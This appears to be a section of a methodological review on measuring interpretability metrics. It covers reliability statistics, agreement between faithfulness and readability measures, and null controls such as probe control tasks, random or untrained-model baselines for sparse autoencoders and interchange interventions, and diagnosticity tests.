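Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) carried out an early psychometric study of interpretability metrics, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They examined metrics that score saliency maps, which are feature attributions for the pixels of an image. They used one network, trained to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, which classified about 86 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly. They made maps of each image with four methods: sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient at each pixel), gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value), deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer) and a version of SHAP (which approximates Shapley values). For comparison, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photograph without using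 the network.

They scored the maps in three ways:

- The most-first score deletes up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and averages the drop in the network's confidence. Higher is better.
- The least-first score deletes pixels from the bottom of the ranking. Lower is better, because unimportant pixels should make little difference.
- The single-pixel score changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in confidence with the values on the map. Higher is better.

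A deleted pixel has to be replaced by something, so they ran each test twice, once with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours.

To borrow tools from psychology, Tomsett and colleagues treated each photograph as a rater who judges all the methods. They then measured how well the raters agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

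Alpha is 1 if a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every photograph, and 0 if the orders are no more alike than expected by chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for the most-first score with 100 deleted pixels and the average colour. This was partly because the score consistently ranked the edge detector low. Excluding the edge detector lowered alpha to 0.37, and using random colours as well lowered it to 0.13. Alpha ranged from 0.05 to 0.28 for the least-first score and from 0.04 to 0.18 for the single-pixel score.

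These low values could come from noise in the metrics or from real differences in how faithful the methods are on each photograph. SHAP could be more faithful than gradient × input on frogs and less faithful on trucks, and then even a perfect metric would rank them differently from one photograph to the next. Redrawing the random colours many times on the same photograph would separate the two explanations, since only noise would change the ranking.

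For their second reliability statistic, Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the photographs on which one method scored well on a metric were also those on which the other methods did. The average correlations ranged from 0.13 for the single-pixel score to 0.67 for the most-first score. They counted a high correlation as a good sign, but it is closer to a bad sign when the metric is used to rank methods. If a score depended only on the photograph, the correlation would be perfect and the metric would be useless for comparing methods.

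The correlations between metrics support this worry. The table gives Spearman correlations across the photographs, separately for each method. A low least-first score is good, so a metric that agrees with it should correlate negatively with it.

| Scores compared | Sign if they agree | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel and most-first | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
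| Single-pixel and least-first | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Most-first and least-first | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most-first with average and with random colours | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Given the direction of the scores, the second row shows weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues describe it as slight anti-correlation and take it as a sign of inconsistency. The scores do conflict in the third row, where SHAP does badly by the least-first score on most of the photographs on which it does well by the most-first score.

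A likely reason is that some photographs are fragile, meaning that the network loses confidence when almost any of their pixels change. Fragility raises both deletion scores, which is good on the most-first test and bad on the least-first test. The results for frogs fit this explanation, because maps of frogs generally had better most-first scores and worse least-first scores than maps of other classes. If this explanation is right, the 0.77 is mostly method variance, because both tests delete pixels from the same photograph and its fragility affects both scores regardless of the map.

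The fourth row is the fairest test of reliability because it compares two procedures for testing the same claim. Both replace the same pixels in the same order and differ only in the replacement colour. The correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 are respectable but leave room for considerable error. If the most-first and single-pixel scores each had a reliability of 0.6, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation for sensitivity analysis from 0.34 to 0.57, but SHAP's would remain 0.00.

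When averaged over all 10,000 photographs, the two scores ranked the methods differently. On the most-first score, gradient × input ranked first with the average colour and SHAP ranked first with random colours. On the least-first score, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best with either filling, and gradient × input came last. Tomsett and colleagues trace part of this reversal to the filling. An edge detector gives its lowest values to flat patches of colour, and painting a flat patch with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Another part comes from the negative values that SHAP and gradient × input give to pixels they treat as evidence against the answer. The least-first test deletes those pixels first, which should raise the network's confidence, but the network was already more than 99 percent confident about 59 percent of the photographs and had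 little confidence to gain. On the 1,600 photographs where its confidence was 80 percent or lower, both methods beat random deletion.

The study covers one network and one task, so it appropriately concludes only that such metrics can be unreliable and that anyone who uses them should run the same checks on their own model.

### Agreement on averages and on single explanations

The averages in this study were very precise even though the photographs hardly agreed with one another. This is not a contradiction. If a score has reliability *r* on one photograph, its average over *n* photographs has the reliability:

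n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Even when *r* is only 0.10, the average over 100 photographs has a reliability of 0.92, and the average over 10,000 has almost no random error. A metric can therefore rank methods consistently and still provide very little information about whether a particular map is faithful. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, though. The choice of replacement colour changed which method ranked first, and testing another 10,000 photographs would not have shown which colour was right.

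Two metrics can also agree about methods and disagree about explanations, or the reverse. Suppose two methods each explain three images:

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Method B | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Within each method, the two metrics rank the explanations in opposite orders, a correlation of −1. But both metrics average 8 for method A and 2 for method B, so they rank the methods in the same order. Pooling all six explanations gives a correlation of 0.86, which mostly reflects the gap between the methods.

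Another problem with rankings of methods is that there are few methods to rank. Four methods have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated metrics will rank them identically about 4 percent of the time, and in exactly reversed order just as often. Even with 13 methods, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.56 to fall outside the range that chance produces 95 percent of the time.

The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the scores are used. A team choosing one method for a whole project can rely on averages, but an auditor checking one explanation of a single suspicious output needs a score that is reliable for individual explanations.

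### Neurons and latents in a small language model

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for units inside a language model in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They sampled 100 neurons and 100 SAE latents from the third of six layers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and scored all 200 for faithfulness and readability (how easily a person can see what a unit stands for).

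Their faithfulness measures change the model's internal activity along the direction that belongs to one unit and record what happens to the output. If *h* is the activity and *v* is the unit's direction, ablating the unit means replacing *h* with:

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

Ablation removes the part of the activity *h* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the new activity is (0, 4). The alternative is a tiny push along *v*, which measures a gradient. The effect of either change can be measured as a difference in the model's error, its whole distribution over next words, its score for the word it predicted, or its score for the word that actually came next. Two changes and four effects give eight combinations, but one was too slow to compute, which left seven measures.

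There were also seven readability measures. Six of them collect words associated with the unit and calculate how closely the words are related. Four of these use the words that activate the unit (the input side), and two use the words that the unit makes more likely (the output side). They measure relatedness either by how often words occur together or by how similar their embeddings are (the lists of numbers that represent words in the model). For the seventh, GPT-4 writes a description of the unit from a few texts that activate it, then uses only the description to predict the unit's activity on text. The closer the prediction is to the actual activity, the higher the score.

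Li and colleagues checked reliability before looking at any agreement. They repeated each measurement, and they also compared the scores across ten batches of 256 passages using Cronbach's alpha. With *J* batches:

alpha = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the batches' variances / variance of the summed scores)

This alpha is 0 if the scores from different batches are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Requiring at least 0.9 on both tests eliminated four of the fourteen measures. The GPT-4 measure varied too much when repeated. The gradient measure based on the model's error and both measures based on words occurring together varied too much between batches.

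Three people rated the readability of all 200 units from 1 to 5, separately for the input and output words. They agreed well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.77 for the input side and 0.75 for the output side. The table gives Spearman correlations between these ratings and three of the automatic measures.

| Automatic measure | Human ratings, input side | Human ratings, output side |
|---|---|---|
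| Embedding similarity of input words | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Embedding similarity of output words | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 descriptions (dropped) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The discarded GPT-4 measure matched people's ratings of the input side almost as well as the best retained measure, and by Pearson's coefficient it did slightly better (0.70 against 0.68). Averaging several runs would probably have improved it further, since noise weakens correlations, but this would have been expensive, at about a dollar per unit. A reliability threshold is a sensible first filter, but it can exclude a noisy measure that is more valid than the consistent ones it keeps.

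The first two rows are also good evidence for the embedding measures. Each measure correlates strongly with human ratings of the same side and weakly with ratings of the other side. On the automatic measures, the two sides correlate below 0.15, so a general quality shared by both sides does not explain the high correlations with human ratings. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske asked for, and its value as evidence depends on human ratings and formulas being very different methods.

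The study does nothing comparable for faithfulness. The remaining faithfulness measures had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another and between 0.0 and 0.3 with readability. The results were similar in other layers and in GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.5 as moderate agreement and the lower correlations with readability as a sign that faithfulness and readability are distinct, as they should be.

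These are values of Kendall's tau, so the faithfulness measures disagree on the order of about a quarter of all pairs of units. Little of this disagreement can be random error. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, and correcting for reliabilities of 0.9 would raise that only to 0.79.

Method variance is a greater concern. Every faithfulness measure changes the model's hidden activity and scores the size of the effect on the output. The remaining readability measures score the similarity of words, although the two on the output side also set the hidden activity to find those words. Any two faithfulness measures in the matrix therefore share a way of scoring as well as a construct, while a faithfulness measure and a readability measure differ in both. One would expect correlations of 0.5 within faithfulness and 0.0 to 0.3 outside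 it whether the measures captured a common construct or shared only a procedure. The procedure seems to explain part of the pattern, because Li and colleagues found higher agreement between measures that used the same kind of change or the same measure of its effect. Two versions that differed only in whether they used the predicted word or the actual next word agreed especially well, because these are often the same word in a well-trained model.

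Mixing neurons with SAE latents may have raised the correlations as well. The latents scored better on average than the neurons on every measure in the comparison. As with methods A and B above, a gap between two groups creates a correlation in the pooled data even if there is none within either group. If the groups are equally large and their averages lie *d* standard deviations apart on both measures, the Pearson correlation from this source alone is:

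(d² / 4) / (1 + d² / 4)

A gap of one standard deviation between the neurons and the latents gives a correlation of 0.2, which would account for much of the relation between faithfulness and readability. A correlation of 0.5 would require a gap of two standard deviations. Pooling is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the faithfulness measures agree, but separate correlations for neurons and latents would be better evidence than pooled ones.

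These measures score a unit by its influence on the output, which is a reasonable thing to want from a unit but is narrower than an accurate account of what the model computes. A latent that responds perfectly to a rare subject would score low if the model used it only slightly, even though nothing about it is inaccurate. The measures also never use the unit's label, so a wrong label would not change the score.

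### Thirteen methods on scanned documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons and covers models that read scanned documents such as forms and receipts. It applies 13 feature-attribution methods to four models on eight datasets and scores the methods with 17 metrics. The correlations are between rankings of the methods, pooled over datasets and models.

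Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another. They include close relatives of the most-first and single-pixel scores from the CIFAR-10 study, where correlations between those two scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect this contrast when one study ranks averages and the other compares single explanations.

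Some of the agreement between the five metrics follows from their formulas. M is the average drop in the model's output when features are deleted from most to least important, and L is the average drop when they are deleted from least to most important. One metric is M, measured against random deletion. Another, the area between the two deletion curves, is M − L. A third, a version of sufficiency, starts from a blank document and adds features back from most to least important. This produces the same partly filled documents as deleting the least important features first, but in reverse order, so it carries the same information as L. These three metrics therefore come from just two curves, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests would be.

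The other two are correlations between attributions and changes in the output, one for single features and the other for random sets of features. All five use the same groups of features and the same blank replacements, so if a replacement confuses the model in some irrelevant way, it can affect all five scores. To limit this, Saifullah and colleagues compared several replacements for each type of input and chose the one that reduced the model's performance least, reasoning that any extra reduction probably came from unfamiliar inputs.

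A sixth metric, Sensitivity-N, correlated with the others at around 0.5 to 0.65. Like faithfulness correlation, it deletes random sets of features. The main difference is that its squared error also penalizes attributions of the wrong size.

Two metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, had no correlation with the rest, and Saifullah and colleagues judged both unsuitable for their setting. Discarding a metric because it disagrees with the majority would be circular, particularly when the majority share a procedure. A better reason to discard these two is that their scores barely varied. Monotonicity gives a score of 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are added back, and 0 if it ever dips. With so many steps there was nearly always a dip, so nearly every score was 0. Infidelity, in a version that adds random noise to the input, gave almost the same score to every method except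 the two based on attention. Scores that vary so little can't correlate much with anything, so the low correlations aren't evidence about what either metric measures.

The sparsity results follow a similar pattern. Three metrics correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.66: the entropy of the attributions, their Gini index, and the share of features with more than a negligible attribution. All three are calculated from the same list of attributions without running the model. The fourth, effective complexity, deletes features from the bottom of the ranking until the output changes noticeably, then counts the features left. It barely correlated with the others, possibly because it uses a different method. But its result also depends on the model, so it may not measure sparsity in the same sense.

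The study compares faithfulness metrics only with one another and sparsity metrics only with one another, so it provides some convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. If faithfulness scores also correlated with sparsity at 0.6, that would suggest that they partly reward short explanations, and correlations within each family cannot rule this out.

### Two metrics for written explanations

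Metrics agree even less on explanations that language models write for their answers in ordinary sentences. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that four models wrote themselves. One of their datasets was ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

The first metric averages three tests. One checks whether the explanation can be used to answer questions that the model generates from it. Another has the model rewrite the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then changes its answer. The last removes the words that the model named as most important and checks whether the model detects that it no longer has enough information. An explanation counts as faithful if its average reaches the dataset's 75th percentile. The second metric uses a single test,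 in which the model makes the smallest edit to the explanation that would support another answer. The explanation counts as faithful if the model then switches to that answer.

The two metrics gave opposite results for 48.3 percent of the explanations on the 310 ECQA questions, averaged over the four models. The figure ranged from 35.8 percent for Mistral-7B to 54.2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Across all six datasets, the figure was 50.4 percent.

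Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. With only two possible verdicts, chance disagreement is at most about 50 percent, so alpha for ECQA is at most 1 − 0.483/0.50, or about 0.03. It is below zero for three of the four models and could be as high as 0.28 for Mistral-7B, which is still poor.

Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-off rather than the tests. On average, 104 explanations passed only the first metric and 46 passed only the second, so the first was more lenient. Even if both metrics had ranked the explanations identically, this difference in leniency would have produced opposite verdicts on (104 − 46)/310, or 19 percent, of them. The cut-off should have passed about a quarter of the explanations, but the 104 that passed only the first metric are already a third of the total. This is probably due to tied scores, since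 every explanation tied at the cut-off passes. Correlating the first metric's raw scores with the second metric's verdicts would avoid the cut-off.

That still leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness, and they advise treating disagreement as measurement uncertainty. But both procedures ask the same model to rewrite its explanation in favour of another answer and then check whether its answer changes. Shared method variance should have made their verdicts agree more often, yet on ECQA they agreed only about half the time, roughly the rate expected from coin tosses.

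## Scores on random features and untrained models

Correlating two metrics is informative only if there is some reason to trust one of them. A null control needs only one metric and something known to lack the property that metric is meant to measure. A metric of what a network has learned should give a low score where nothing was learned. A high score there must reflect something else, such as the structure of the input or the flexibility of the measuring procedure, and is discriminant evidence against the metric. The edge detector in the CIFAR-10 study, which ignored the network, was a null control.

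Controls that use random labels, random explanations or random models each remove something different, so a metric can pass one and fail another.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property, such as each word's part of speech. High accuracy could mean that the activity encodes grammar, or that the probe used the activity only to identify the word and itself learned which part of speech goes with each word.

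To separate these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 tags. A word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can only memorize them word by word. They then defined:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

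These are their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest one learns random tags nearly as well as real ones. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word's identity easier to extract.

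That explanation points to a weakness in the control, which is supposed to isolate the probe's own contribution. The control task requires the word's identity, and the model supplies it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that the probe was the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the task itself. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control gives it one tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorization.

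Selectivity measures how much better a probe does than it would by memorizing words. The control rules out only that shortcut, so Barez and colleagues go too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the model genuinely encodes the property.

Other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure,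 and guessing gives 0.5.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE's decoder gives each latent a direction, which is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting either the decoder or the encoder:

- Frozen decoder: each latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
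- Soft-frozen decoder: directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine what activates each latent, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs, each with 73,728 latents, on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and compared them on three popular metrics. Automated interpretability resembles the GPT-4 measure in Li and colleagues' study, but it scores how accurately a language model predicts from a latent's description which of 100 texts activate that latent. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately that latent classifies them. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model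 should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there, and the score averages success at changing one fact and preserving the other.

The headline scores for trained SAEs and their random versions are 0.90 and 0.87 on automated interpretability, 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 and 0.73 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, so good scores on these metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

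The conclusion about certification is right, but "match" is too strong. The headline scores come from different baselines, and the full results are less uniform:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within 0.80 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder within 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Decoder within 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
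| Decoder frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

(Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the SAE reproduces. The headline 0.69 for probing comes from another frozen decoder, whose random directions follow the overall spread of the model's activity.)

The 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still learn a lot.

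The editing score falls as the decoder is given less freedom to change during training, reaching 0.56 when the decoder is frozen. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve everything. The frozen decoder scores 0.06 above that level and the trained SAE scores 0.22 above it, so causal editing does respond to learned directions in this model. It responds much less in Llama-3-8B, where the trained SAEs scored only about 0.53. One baseline there collapsed completely and explained none of the variance, but still scored 0.485.

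Automated interpretability and sparse probing use only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so high scores for frozen-decoder baselines are weak evidence against either metric. The frozen encoder is the proper null control for both. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. The metric evidently separates the two, although it also gives good scores to many random latents. Sparse probing separates them less well, since the frozen encoder scores 0.14 above chance and the trained SAE 0.22. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by luck.

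Their significance tests are also evidence against a tie, since trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences because each side had only three training runs. The headline gaps also have to be judged against noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeatedly evaluated one fixed SAE and estimated that a gap between two single evaluations must exceed about 0.035 on sparse probing, or 0.016 on automated interpretability, to be reliable.

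Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), interprets the results the same way. It cites a test that used latents to control GPT-2's circuit for filling in names, in which a random baseline did much worse than trained SAEs.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Another null control is to train the SAE normally, but on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with two scrambled versions, one with random weights throughout and one that kept the trained word embeddings. They also ran the trained model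 on noise, giving each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

Their version of automated interpretability marks words in a passage and asks a language model whether the marks fit the latent's description. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise inputs were near chance. The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models.

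The noise inputs suggest that this happens because a random network still receives the same embedding each time a word occurs, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". Such latents are easy to describe, and the descriptions predict their activity well.

Heap and colleagues expected trained models to have more abstract latents, and they measured abstractness with the entropy formula that Bhatt and colleagues used for the complexity of attributions. They applied it to each word's share of a latent's total activity in the texts that activate the latent most, so a latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds to many words has a high entropy. Average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but it was generally lower in random models and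 did not rise. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the noise inputs had the highest entropy. But only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, so using the two measures together shows a difference that the average interpretability score does not.

Targeted probe perturbation, another SAE metric, removes the latents most relevant to one concept and checks that a probe for that concept loses more accuracy than probes for other concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that random models scored higher than trained ones on this metric, but cautions that the score is relative to each model's own probes, which start out much less accurate in a random model. Chanin's results avoid that problem because they come from a fixed model, with the SAE trained for longer. When the test removed 500 latents, the score fell as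 training went on, which is difficult to reconcile with using it to measure quality.

### Is the structure in the text?

The main reply to these results is that a random network can have interpretable features because text itself has structure. Any given word or topic is absent from most passages, so a few active features can describe each passage. A random layer need not destroy this. Suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of feature values, mostly zero, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives:

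*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

A random network may change the directions of features while leaving the same few active. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility and also find signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more. On the first view, the SAE finds real features of the random network. The network has a direction for "papers", and the description of that latent is accurate.

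I think this reply succeeds as a defence of automated interpretability in a narrow sense.

The score measures how well a short description predicts a latent's activity, and Heap and colleagues' results don't show that it does this badly. But a high score doesn't establish that the latent reflects something the model learned. Sparse probing has the same limitation, since a latent for a single word may identify a topic without any help from training. Causal editing is different, because an untrained model has no facts about Paris to edit. Structure in the text therefore can't explain a high score on causal editing, and the relevant control is a random SAE on a trained model.

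Even given this reply, some metrics can still detect learning. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE, and repeats the search on random weights. The average score was 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for its random version, with similar gaps in two other models. The paper attributes the random model's margin over chance (0.5) to similarities between input embeddings. Text structure therefore accounts for about a third of the trained model's margin over chance, and training accounts for the rest.

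Controls can also narrow a claim without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses an SAE to detect traces of fine-tuning in a model's activations. A set of random directions detected them about as strongly, so the paper does not call the result an "SAE signature". It adds that one random set shows only that detection doesn't require the trained SAE, not that any set of directions would work.

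### Flexible maps on random networks

Some researchers make a stronger claim than that a feature is present: they claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They test this with interchange interventions. Take the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". One proposed algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. To test it, a researcher runs the network on a second sentence in which the first person is the giver, and copies the part of the hidden activity that supposedly stores this fact into the run on the original sentence. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi". The score is:

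interchange intervention accuracy = share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's

The stored fact may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rearranges the hidden activity so that the fact occupies a few known coordinates. They swap those coordinates and then reverse the map. A linear map can only rotate or reflect the activity, while a nonlinear map can itself be a neural network.

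Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, a perfect one exists for any algorithm that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activity, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible answer.
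- The network's layers and units can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify the inputs behind any swapped activity, and the third lets it select activity that produces the required answer. The map can then work like a very large lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting.

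The proof does not cover random networks, which violate its last assumption, so the evidence about them is experimental. On the name task, nonlinear maps reached near-perfect accuracy on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. On a simpler task that compares pairs of inputs, the most complex maps exceeded 80 percent accuracy on a random network.

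A random network may well preserve text structure such as the order of the names, but this is a weak justification for its score, because the claim under test is that the network uses this order to choose an answer. When the network can't do the task, the map must be supplying the missing computation, much as Hewitt and Liang's large probe supplied the random tags.

A high score is better evidence when the map is linear or is tested on names absent from its training data. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance, though they sometimes exceeded it. Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps had low accuracy on names they had not been trained on. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and a linear map will miss anything the network encodes nonlinearly.

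### Reporting a score against its baselines

Mechanistic Validity, an online guide to evidence in interpretability, recommends reporting such a score with two baselines and the differences from them. In its invented example, a component has an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48:

| | Score | Difference from 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in the trained model | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Same procedure on the untrained model | 0.33 | 0.15 |

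The first difference estimates what the component's activity adds to random directions, and the second estimates what training adds to the architecture and the input. They should not be added together, because both are comparisons with the same score. Each needs its own confidence interval. If the interval for the first runs from 0.02 to 0.18, the component probably scores higher than random directions, but how much higher is very uncertain.

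For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, repeating the training where possible, and comparing the new SAE with the baselines separately on each metric. The baseline should also randomize the part of the SAE that the metric uses, which for automated interpretability is the encoder.

Subtracting a baseline has a cost when the differences are used to rank methods. If scores and baselines vary equally across the methods, have the same reliability *r* and correlate at *c*, then:

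reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtraction removes much of the real variation that the scores share, but their random errors remain. A ranking by differences therefore needs more repeated runs than a ranking by raw scores to be equally reliable.

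Rejecting every null control does not show that a metric measures what it is intended to measure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labels each SAE latent with the next word most over-represented where the latent is active, and accepts the label if the word is more than four times as common there as usual. This test rejected all 16 null latents, which included random directions and latents that were almost never active. The paper then ablated strongly labelled latents to see whether the model got worse at predicting the labelled word in particular. This happened for 45 percent of them, compared with 0.5 percent of control latents that were active about as often. The labels therefore carry information, but more than half lacked this causal support. Some of those latents may have had effects too small for the ablation test to detect, so 55 percent is not an estimate of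 how many labels are wrong.

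## Tests on explanations and features whose right answer is known

Null controls test how a metric behaves when there is nothing to find. But the explanations researchers rank usually all contain some information, and the metric has to give the best score to the most accurate one. Researchers can check whether it does only when they know the right answer, either because they altered the model or because they built its features.

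### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a simple measure of how well a metric F does this. Take two explanations of the same output, u and v:

diagnosticity = P(F gives u the better score, given that u is more faithful than v)

This is the share of pairs with a known order that the metric orders correctly. Guessing gives 50 percent if there are no ties.

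Chan and colleagues had no pairs of explanations with a known order, so they made pairs whose order seemed safe to assume. In each pair, the explanation assumed to be faithful came from an attribution method such as LIME or gradients, and the unfaithful one gave every word a random number between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT (a language model from 2018) and a smaller convolutional network. The table gives the average diagnosticity in percent.

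| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity (correlates importance with the probability as words are added back) | 73.3 | 74.9 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of deleting each word | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of top words to delete before the answer changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8.1 | 10.5 |

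Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and need at most five runs of the model per explanation. Monotonicity needs one run per word, or 193 for an average film review. The recommendation makes sense for saving compute, but the top three metrics are nearly tied on the convolutional network, and sufficiency scores only 0.3 points higher than monotonicity on both models.

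The score in the bottom row is far below chance because the formula counts ties as failures. Deleting one word rarely changes the answer, so most pairs tie at 0. The metric is nearly useless for choosing between two explanations, but it does not rank the random one higher 92 percent of the time. Counting each tie as half a success would make the 50 percent baseline meaningful for every metric.

A more serious weakness is that the test uses random numbers as its unfaithful explanations, and nobody needs a metric to reject those. A method that highlighted emotional words in every review, without using the classifier at all, would probably also score higher than random numbers. The test includes no explanations that are plausible but false, which are the misleading ones that matter.

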